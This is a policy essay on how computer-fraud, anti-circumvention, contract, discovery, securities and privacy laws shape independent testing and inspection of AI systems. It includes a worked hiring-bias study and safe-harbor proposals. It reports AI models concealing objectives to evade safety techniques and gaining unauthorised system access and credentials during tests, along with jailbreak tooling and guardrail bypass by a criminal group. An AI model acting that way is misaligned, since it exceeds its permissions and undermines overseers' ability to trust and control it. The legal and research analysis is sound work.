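The proposal depends most on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the company alone decides, it can withdraw its promise from anyone whose findings it dislikes. In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" on this point, although it says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the rules.

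Some developers offered researchers partial protection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though it was unclear exactly what this covered. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" of its API but did not explicitly promise not to sue.

### HackerOne's version

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which turns much of the legal half into a standard commitment that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. The commitment covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. HackerOne mentions no protection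 against account suspension in its announcement.

*Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for customers and researchers, says the framework covers unintended outputs and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. That makes it broader than policies such as IBM's (2025), which protects only research into security flaws. The guide also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and says they may not remove protection retroactively. But adopting the framework does not change which systems a bounty covers, so a researcher still has to check that the model she wants to test is included.

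No leading AI developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the framework. At the launch, HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter, and in May 2026 the AI safe harbor entry in the public record of Anthropic's bounty was blank. An earlier Anthropic programme, now closed, did carry HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research (Anthropic, 2026). Even that older version, which dates from 2022, covered only 171 of the 590 programmes that pwnkit counted. Researchers can check whether a company has adopted the framework by looking for a badge on its HackerOne page.

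### What a company cannot promise

A company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Its permission still helps, because the access offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require a lack of authorization, and a researcher can answer such a charge by showing written consent. A company can also make a prosecution less likely by not reporting the researcher to the police. GitHub, for example, promises not to notify law enforcement about good-faith violations of its bounty policy.

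A developer's consent does not protect testers from liability for crimes unrelated to access. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly generating certain images can be illegal even when the purpose is to test a safeguard. A developer also cannot waive export controls, because the government imposes them.

A hiring vendor may rent its model from one company and its servers from another, and its promise doesn't stop either company from enforcing its own rights. If the test breaks the model supplier's usage policy, the supplier could cut off the vendor, so the vendor has a reason to refuse permission even if it has nothing to hide.

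### A hiring model tested four ways

Suppose a team at a nonprofit American university wants to know whether a commercial model scores job applicants differently by race. The vendor, based in California, lets job seekers use the model through a website and a phone app, and sells employers access through an API. Its terms ban scripts on the website, false registration details and reverse engineering, but allow API customers to test the model with invented résumés. The vendor offers no safe harbor and has not yet objected to anything.

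The team plans to use a script to send 10,000 pairs of résumés, or 20,000 queries in all. The résumés in each pair are identical except for the applicant's name. The team also wants to open 25 accounts for fictional applicants, examine the encrypted copy of the model in the phone app, and share the results with a colleague abroad.

| Part of the plan | Main law | Exposure | Cheapest lawful change | What the study loses |
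|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 scripted queries | Contract; section 1201 if the script defeats an access control | No fixed sum for breach; in theory $4 million to $50 million under section 1201 | Pay for the API | Anything the website does differently |
| 25 fictional accounts | Contract; computer fraud law if the vendor has told the team to stay away | No fixed sum for breach; up to a year in prison for a basic access offence | Open one API account in the team's name and put the fictional people only in the résumés | Effects of an applicant's account history, location or device |
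| Encrypted model in the app | Section 1201, and the contract's ban on reverse engineering | $200 to $2,500 for one act of circumvention; no fixed sum for breach | Use the app normally and leave the encryption alone | A view of how the model reaches its scores |
| Colleague abroad | Export law, if the material is controlled | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation | Share the scores and the paper, but no code or weights | The colleague cannot examine the model itself |

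A $50 million award is very unlikely, and the team is much more likely to lose its account halfway through the project. To award that much, a court would have to find that the website's bot detection was an access control, that the script circumvented it, and that each query was a separate act. The university could also ask for the waiver of damages available to innocent nonprofits, though it would struggle to get it if its lawyers had warned it about the barrier.

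The API removes this problem, but the vendor might limit how much the team can use it, and a smaller sample makes the result less precise. If the team tests *n* pairs of résumés and the model treats the two résumés differently in a share *d* of those pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the groups is roughly 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*), as long as the gap is small. If 10% of pairs get different decisions, 10,000 pairs give a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, and 1,000 pairs give about 2. The smaller study would probably detect a five-point gap but could easily miss a one-point gap.

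An OpenAI research grant would not pay for the vendor's API. If the vendor had built its product on an OpenAI model, the team could use the grant's $1,000 to test that model directly, provided each query cost no more than five cents. Those tests would not cover anything the vendor had added to the model.

At first, the fictional accounts carry little risk of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, given *Sandvig* and the Justice Department's charging policy. The risk rises sharply if the vendor sends a cease-and-desist letter and the team continues. The team should also drop the accounts if the vendor asks for identity documents, since forging them could lead to charges under other criminal laws, such as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. If the fictional people applied for real jobs, they would also waste the time of employers who had not agreed to the test.

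The team could study the effect of account history by recruiting 25 volunteers who already have accounts. The team would lose some experimental control, because no two volunteers have histories that differ in only one respect.

Decrypting the app's model is the clearest violation in the plan, but it carries the smallest statutory damages. The vendor's legal fees, which a court can order the team to pay, could be far more than the $2,500 in damages. The security research exemption probably would not help, because the team is looking for bias rather than security flaws. Judging by Goyal and colleagues' simulations, the team would lose fairly little in a comparison of two groups if it left the encryption alone. But without decrypting the model, the team could not confirm that the app and the API use the same one.

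If the team needed to know, it could ask the vendor for an unlocked copy. The vendor would probably want a confidentiality agreement, and the team should refuse any clause that lets the vendor veto publication. The vendor could use such a clause to suppress the findings, and by accepting it the team might also lose the export exclusion for fundamental research.

Export law is unlikely to restrict sharing the results, because scores for invented résumés don't reveal controlled technology. The team should get advice before sharing them if the colleague is in an embargoed country or works for a blacklisted organisation. It should not send her a program for unlocking the app, because section 1201 separately restricts sharing such tools.

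The team also has to decide when to approach the vendor. If it asks for everything at the start, the vendor may send a letter telling the team to stay away, which would make even ordinary queries riskier. The API study needs no special permission, so the team can finish it first and then ask for the unlocked model and some labelled test accounts. If the vendor refuses, the team still has a study to publish.

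## Older laws that open AI systems to inspection by accident

A company that refuses to show researchers its records may still have to show some of them to a person who sues it, to prospective shareholders, or to a privacy regulator. Lawmakers and judges wrote the rules that require this to settle civil disputes, protect investors and safeguard personal data. Since 2023, disclosures under these rules have included facts about OpenAI and Anthropic that no independent tester could have learned by sending prompts.

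### Training data in a locked room

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial. The federal rules for this process, called discovery, date from 1938. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 over the use of authors' work to train its models, and that the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.

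In February 2024 the *Times* asked to see which of its articles OpenAI had used. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect its training data, but told the court that September that it had no efficient way to search the data itself. The court therefore ordered a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. According to a July motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), this took dozens of emails and calls and many trips across the country.

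The publishers also allege that OpenAI had been able to search the data all along, and had looked for their articles before the first of them sued. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when the court made an OpenAI witness testify a second time. The court does not appear to have ruled on these allegations.

In September the publishers said 10.8 million articles had been taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Nobody could have worked out such a figure from OpenAI's public summary of its training data.

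### Twenty million conversations

The plaintiffs also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their work to its users, which only OpenAI's records of real conversations could show. In June 2025 Stein told OpenAI to keep preserving those logs, Law360 reports. The dispute then centred on a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the order did not affect business, university or API customers.

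OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample and offered instead to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. OpenAI (2025) warned the court that producing the logs before it had finished removing identifying details would "drastically exacerbate the privacy risk".

The concern was reasonable, because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. In 2006 AOL posted about 20 million search queries on the open internet with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at the *Times* identified one woman from her searches. But the ChatGPT logs would go only to people bound by a court order.

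Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections that satisfied the judges: the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that some of the material is for "attorneys' eyes only". In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

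OpenAI published the main results of the news publishers' cases in a redacted brief asking Stein to rule for it without a trial. The table is based on OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), so it gives the company's account of both sides' work.

| Test | Who ran it | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million logs | 24 verbatim copies, or 0.00012% |
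| Search of real conversations | Publishers' experts | ChatGPT logs | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| Prompts about chosen works | OpenAI's expert | 710 works, over 68,000 answers | No copies |
| Prompts designed to force copying | OpenAI's expert | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of a work's content |
| Prompts designed to force copying | Experts for three publishers or groups | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works |

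These rates are very low, but ChatGPT has many users. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies. A search for exact wording also misses close paraphrases, which the publishers complain about too. They have asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, alleging that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of the logs they requested.

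The forced-copying tests show how much more a litigant can do than an ordinary tester. The publishers' experts sent more than 12,000 times as many prompts as the hypothetical bias study of a hiring model, and they could use OpenAI's unreleased models. In 2024, OpenAI had called the *Times*'s tens of thousands of attempts hacking.

Much of what the two sides learned remains secret. PPC Land describes redacted traffic figures and revenue comparisons in the September filings, and the full text of a brief OpenAI filed in October is under seal, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Some internal messages are public, and *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". As of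 mid-November, Stein had not decided whether the training was fair use.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first describe the main risks of buying them, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic filed its disclosure on 26 October 2026, and about 90 of the document's roughly 300 pages concern risks.

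*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes the figure in its title from Anthropic's S-1 filing. Anthropic also told investors why such reliance on its models could be dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model that did not share its developers' aims could therefore undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. The company added that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how far they share its aims "may decline as a result".

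Anthropic gave more detail about past incidents, disclosing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's concession that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete".

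A week later Anthropic amended the filing. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that the amended version included a new warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Outsiders would find it very hard to establish this by testing Claude, because the threshold depends on how fast work is going inside the company.

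State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) stresses that a company is legally liable for its risk factors in a way it is not for ordinary public warnings. This liability gives Anthropic a reason not to hide a serious danger, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of, so a warning is little evidence that the company thinks the harm is likely. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made before it went public.

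The filing's long discussion of risk did not satisfy critics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling its models as a mostly routine problem. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors.

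No regulator has checked the claims either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) must state that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Securities law gives researchers no right to the logs of the password incident or the method behind the 90% figure.

### What an Italian regulator found, and lost

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them. In 2011, the Austrian student Max Schrems used such a request under an earlier law to obtain about 1,200 pages from Facebook, including messages he had deleted. The GDPR also lets people demand an explanation of some automated decisions, as CK did in Vienna.

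These rights are harder to use against a chatbot, because a company cannot easily look up a person in a model's weights the way it can look up a customer's account. In 2024 noyb, a privacy group that Schrems founded, complained that OpenAI could neither correct the wrong birth date ChatGPT gave for a public figure nor explain where it came from.

Regulators can demand more than individuals can. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban within days and began an investigation. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about a month later, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training.

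Those changes outlasted the Garante's conclusions. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that it found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis. The authority also alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the March breach, publish a proper privacy policy or check users' ages, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*.

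In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten reasons for overturning it, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction. The GDPR generally leaves cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, but it chose Ireland in early 2024, while the Italian investigation was still open. The court never considered whether the training was lawful, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) emphasises that the ruling did not find OpenAI innocent.

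The ruling also reduced what the public could learn. The Garante had ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represented OpenAI, describes the campaign's subject as AI model training and confirms that the court annulled this order too. By then the Garante had removed its decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

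### Answers to other people's questions

Researchers who rely on these laws get answers only to questions that somebody else chose. The 20 million ChatGPT logs could help show how the chatbot responds to suicidal people, but the publishers' experts were looking for newspaper articles. Anthropic's lawyers had to consider what might lower the value of its shares, which may not include dangers that fall mainly on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. The Garante could ask only about personal data, not about a model's ability to help design a weapon.

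The people who see the evidence can rarely share it. Under a protective order like those proposed in *Pickett*, an expert who noticed an unrelated safety problem in the logs could not freely publish it. Data protection officials must also keep business secrets. Companies publish their prospectuses but not the test results and incident records behind them.

Access can also end before anyone has an answer. If OpenAI settled with the publishers, they would have no further reason to inspect its data, and Stein might never rule on what they found. The Houston teachers' settlement left the software that rated them uninspected. A developer can delay a prospectus as long as it can raise enough money privately. OpenAI escaped the Italian fine without having to show that it had obeyed the law.

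### The TRAIN Act

Four US senators, two from each party, have proposed turning part of copyright discovery into a right that people can use without suing. Under the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), known as the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner could find out whether a developer had trained a generative AI model on her work. She would:

1. ask the clerk of any federal trial court for a subpoena;
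2. swear that she believes in good faith that the developer used her work; and
3. promise to use what she receives only to protect her rights.

If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge weighing the evidence. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the training material, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which of the requester's works it had used. A court could punish the requester for making the request in bad faith.

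Senator Peter Welch (2024), the bill's lead sponsor, modelled the procedure on the subpoenas that copyright owners use against internet piracy. Congress created those subpoenas in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which also contains section 1201. In the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), Welch argued that small creators had no reliable way to check whether a company had used their work. The general summaries that California now requires will not show a novelist whether a model was trained on her book.

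Using the bill would take far less time and work than discovery, which took the publishers two years of motions and hearings. Developers would also have a reason to answer the subpoena, because a court would presume that those who ignored it had copied the work. That presumption would matter less to a company that admits copying and argues fair use, but a court could still enforce the subpoena in the usual ways.

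The bill would help people who inspect AI systems less than it would help authors. A copyright owner could ask only about her own works, and could not share the records without permission. A researcher who had written a set of test questions might own the copyright in them, and could use a subpoena to find out whether a model had been trained on them before it was tested. But she would have sworn to use the records only to protect her rights, so publishing a paper about the model's inflated score could break that promise. The bill would not help someone who wanted to know whether the training data was biased or included instructions for making a toxin.

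Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version of the TRAIN Act on 22 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain* (2026). *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill. The White House has asked Congress not to interfere with the courts' decision on fair use. The bill leaves that question open and deals only with who may see the evidence. Neither chamber had passed it by late November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

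## Weighing whether these laws help or hinder oversight

Some old laws have brought out facts about AI companies that no tester could have found, while others keep testers away from the same companies. To judge a law's effect on oversight, a reader can estimate three things:

1. how many good-faith inspections it stops;
2. how much misuse it stops; and
3. how much information it brings out.

Each estimate should cover only the difference the law makes. If a provider would have closed a researcher's account anyway, computer fraud law did not end her study. No formula combines the three estimates, because nobody can say how many bias audits would make up for one stolen model.

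Overlapping legal rules complicate the comparison. Suppose a contract and section 1201 both forbid a researcher to decrypt the model on her phone, and either alone would deter her. Repealing only one would change nothing, so someone who examined each rule separately would conclude that neither stops the study, although together they do. A legislature therefore also needs to ask what would happen if every rule that blocks the same study stopped applying at once.

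Hardly anyone wants to legalise breaking into computers, and most reformers want to keep the ban but add an exception for good-faith research. The exception would do harm only through the extra misuse it allowed, which may be far less than all the misuse the law now prevents.

### Counting studies that nobody started

Most of the evidence on whether these laws deter research comes from asking researchers, because research that never happened leaves few traces. A researcher may drop a project because it would take too long, she lacks data and she fears a lawsuit, and she may not know which reason decided it. Much of the evidence also concerns people who look for security flaws, not people who test AI for bias.

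*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who look for software flaws. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists, and *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) interviewed researchers in Britain and the United States. The table lists these studies alongside Ojewale and colleagues' interviews with AI auditors.

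| Study | Who took part | How they came to take part | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers who look for software flaws | Emails to 1,369 people who used security mailing lists | 49% had feared legal action, 22% had received a legal threat and under 2% had faced a lawsuit |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists | An open online form, promoted on blogs and social media | About half had received a legal threat, and 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work |
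| Park and Thomas | 36 researchers and 8 professionals who support them | The researchers all had experience of legal risk | Accounts of 130 projects and incidents over three decades |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 35 AI auditors | Professional contacts and referrals | Some feared legal liability or retaliation, but the paper gives no count |

To avoid leading respondents, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked about legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of time or computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others on average. About a quarter, or roughly 29 people, said fear of legal action had made them change or drop a project. If nobody who ignored the invitation had done so, the share would be 2% of everyone the team contacted. It could be much higher, but too few people replied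 to tell how much. Some answers also conflict, since a quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action agreed elsewhere that legal concerns had kept them from studying a product.

Doe and Whittaker expected their open form to attract people who had received threats, though 23% of respondents reported none. Their 44% figure includes fear of criminals as well as lawyers, so it overstates the effect of law alone. Of those who had received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work, and only 8% reported a lawsuit. Employers sometimes made the decision to retract. The retraction and lawsuit figures are mildly reassuring about finished work, but they don't capture research that people avoided altogether.

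*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) is based on interviews with researchers selected because they had already run into legal risk, so it cannot establish how common the problem is. It is better evidence of how the problem affects researchers. Some dropped projects, avoided whole areas or kept the flaws they found to themselves. When a law against hacking deters researchers from reporting flaws, the flaws stay unfixed and systems are easier to hack. Unreported flaws also attract buyers, and one researcher turned down a large sum from a stranger who wanted both the flaws and the researcher's silence. Participants named contracts as a source of risk more often than any statute, followed by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and then the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

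Ojewale and colleagues interviewed auditors about their tools and unmet needs, so it is more telling that some of them brought up the law. One journalist complained of "how much lawyering I need to even get one tool off the ground". Organisations asked another auditor what liability they would take on by auditing a system, and some hired a contractor to take it on instead.

Researchers can also keep fearing a legal rule after it has changed. Three years after *Van Buren*, a paper by Ojewale and colleagues still warned that an auditor who breaks a platform's terms may be criminally liable, although a breach of terms is seldom enough by itself since that decision. A study of how worried researchers are may therefore reflect an outdated understanding of the law, and a ruling that permits more research will not lead to more of it if researchers don't know about the ruling.

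### What AI researchers have reported

More than 350 people signed the open letter that accompanied the safe harbor proposal in March 2024. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's warning that companies' terms discourage malicious use but exempt no good-faith research, "leaving researchers at risk of account suspension or even legal reprisal". The signatures are evidence that many people in the field shared this concern, but not that any of them had abandoned a study, because people also sign letters on principle or on behalf of colleagues.

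Some of the letter's organisers used it as evidence when they asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201. In the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), they argued that the number of signatures made a widespread chilling effect likely. They also repeated the story of the artist Midjourney had banned. That case is well documented, but he had already published his findings, and the ban did not stop him from joining the campaign.

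The same memorandum cites better evidence in a footnote, a 2024 paper by Deng, Liu and colleagues, who built a system called Masterkey that writes jailbreak prompts automatically. They wrote that they ran only "a small experiment" on one point because of rate limits and the risk of losing their accounts. They reported this as part of their method, not in answer to a campaigner's question, so there is less reason to suspect exaggeration. A provider can limit usage and close accounts on its own servers without help from any statute.

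The Copyright Office refused the exemption for much the same reason, finding that the evidence did not tie the harm to section 1201. The researchers had argued that the Office had granted related exemptions without requiring lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters as proof. They were right that a threat can discourage people without reaching a courtroom, but the Office needed evidence that section 1201 was the law discouraging them, and a letter about terms of service and liability in general could not provide it.

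At least one tester did blame the section directly. Boucher, who had lost his account on an AI platform, wrote that learning what the Digital Millennium Copyright Act says had made him "extremely reluctant" to do similar work anywhere. He was urging the Office to grant the exemption, and he described studies he might avoid in future rather than any he had abandoned. His case still illustrates the problem of overlapping laws, because the statute gave him another reason to stop after the loss of his account.

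The Copyright Office was probably right that an exemption alone would have enabled few chatbot studies in 2024. But section 1201 can still do harm. If providers agreed to stop suspending good-faith testers, the statute could become the main obstacle to their research.

### What the laws have stopped

On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that they allegedly used stolen credentials and custom software to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. They were making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft brought claims for computer fraud, circumvention, trademark violations and racketeering, plus two under Virginia law.

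Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who modified and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The court's early orders let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global Cybercrime Network Exploiting Generative AI*. Members then speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, TechTarget reports. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It was also preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad, according to Tech Monitor.

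Microsoft's suit is good evidence that old statutes can work quickly against a new kind of abuse. Microsoft had a website shut down and suspects identified within about ten weeks, and it did not need a law about AI. It is harder to say how much abuse the suit prevented, because the account of its effects comes mainly from Microsoft, and other sellers of stolen access may have taken over the customers.

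The case is much weaker evidence against an exception for researchers. Congress had stolen credentials in mind when it legislated in the 1980s, and nobody who uses them to make sexual images for paying customers could pass a test of good faith. Microsoft also brought six kinds of claim, so it would probably have obtained its orders without the circumvention claim. Even the Justice Department's computer crime section, which has good reason to want strong laws against hackers, told the Copyright Office that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs should be exempt from section 1201.

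The suit could still cause trouble for testers because Microsoft told the court that the group's tools were "specifically designed to bypass the safety guardrails" of AI services. A researcher's automated jailbreak fits the same description, even though she may have paid for her account and may intend to report what she finds. If a court based liability on bypassing the guardrails rather than on stealing the keys, Microsoft would be no better protected against thieves, and testers could face a claim that the Copyright Office thought unlikely to succeed.

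In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while setting up a technology company in China. Without the Act, Google could still have sued him for breaking his employment agreement, but the threat of damages does little to deter someone who can move his business overseas. Giving auditors a right to inspect AI systems would not have protected him, because he was an employee taking designs.

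Ding had already taken the files when prosecutors charged him. His conviction may discourage other engineers, but nobody can count how many thefts or studies these laws have prevented. People who defend the laws often ask researchers to prove that the laws deter research, though they could not prove that the laws deter theft.

Computer fraud and anti-circumvention laws reveal little about AI companies. Lawsuits under them can expose people who abuse AI, as Microsoft's did, but the disclosures about OpenAI and Anthropic came mostly from discovery rules, securities law and privacy law. These disclosures are no reason to keep a ban on testing, because a country could relax the ban without losing them.

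### Whether accidental law favours incumbents

Critics argue that laws written for other technologies favour the companies that already lead the market, because those companies write the contracts and can let in only friendly inspectors. A civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the people who get access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues helped two academics and two independent researchers write to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking permission to look for security flaws in one product from each. Among the cases the team could classify, companies agreed to 13 of 33 requests from the academics and 2 of 20 from the independent researchers. Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. Two other researchers had dropped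 out beforehand because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with or that helped to fund their work. The sample was small and included no AI developers, but the gap suggests that a system based on permission favours researchers with university backing, as well as the companies that grant permission.

There is also a respectable case for relying on the existing laws. Contracts give companies less power than their wording suggests, because courts have dismissed several claims against scrapers and critics, and AI developers have rarely sued to enforce their terms. The same laws also constrain the leading companies. Anthropic used its terms to cut off OpenAI, and OpenAI had to hand over millions of conversations under discovery rules dating from 1938. A new statute might favour incumbents even more, since they can afford lobbyists to influence it and staff to handle compliance.

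Incumbents do seem to benefit, partly because of their contracts and partly because they control access to their models. A provider runs the model on its own computers, so it could turn testers away even if all its contract terms were void. It gives up that control only if it publishes the model's weights. The contract adds the threat of legal action.

### Whom a vague law deters

Many researchers believe that vague laws discourage careful people more than malicious ones. A participant in Park and Thomas's study said, "Researchers publish their results; bad actors don't" (quoted in *Above the Parapets* (2026)). In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 74% of the researchers put their names on their published work. The developers of Storm-2139's tools, by contrast, were anonymous until Microsoft identified them.

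Vagueness in a law matters most to people whose conduct might be legal. In a simple model, a person runs a test only if its value to her, *B*, is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance she sees of legal trouble and *L* is what she would lose. A graduate student with a visa and a career ahead of her has a large *L*, and publishing under her own name raises *p*. If the law clearly allowed her test, *p* would fall almost to zero. Clarifying the borderline would hardly change *p* for someone who logs in with stolen passwords, which is illegal either way.

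Much of the fear also appears to come from doubt about the law rather than from court penalties. Some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents seemed unable to judge how much risk they faced, and 73% of those who received legal threats consulted a lawyer. A lawyer told Park and Thomas that appearing on a client's behalf is often enough to make a vendor back down. The Copyright Office's opinion on jailbreaks may have a similar effect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* suggests that researchers could use the opinion to answer a baseless threat, but warns that it is not an exemption.

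The best defense of these laws is that a provider cannot tell which testers are careful. At the Copyright Office's hearing in April 2024, Morgan Reed of ACT | The App Association told researchers that anyone who tests a system without warning its owner is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker". Steven Englund, a lawyer for copyright owners, added that people who exceed rate limits may be taking scarce computing power from other customers (U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024)). On this view, attackers could follow the terms of a precise exception to claim its protection, whereas a looser rule lets a judge consider what the person was actually doing. The laws also fall well short of deterring every careful tester. In the 2017 survey, 31% of those who had feared legal action said these fears had not kept them from studying a product. Longpre and colleagues, who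 want more protection for researchers, concede that OpenAI often enforces its usage policy laxly.

Reed's point supports blocking suspicious accounts during a test more than it supports keeping researchers uncertain about lawsuits afterwards. There is therefore good reason to think that vague law mainly deters careful people, though no study has compared how many attackers and how many researchers a given law turns away. Deterring researchers also matters more now that AI can find flaws quickly. According to the summary in *Above the Parapets*, Anthropic had reported using AI to find 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had a fix at the time of writing. When attackers can search that fast, a researcher who stays silent about a flaw is less likely to be the only person who knows of it.

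### Old law while legislatures wait

Defenders of broad old laws say that they are better than nothing while legislatures decide what to do. Storm-2139 and Ding are their best examples, because Congress had passed no general law on AI misuse and victims could not wait for one. Courts and officials can also narrow an old law as problems appear, as the Supreme Court did in *Van Buren* and the Justice Department did in its charging policy. A ban on using other people's passwords is still current, while a statute drafted in 2023 to deal with chatbots might already be out of date.

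The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows the risk of relying on broad laws. The order took effect immediately, as defenders of such laws would want, but for more than two weeks it also kept out testers who could have told officials whether the danger was real.

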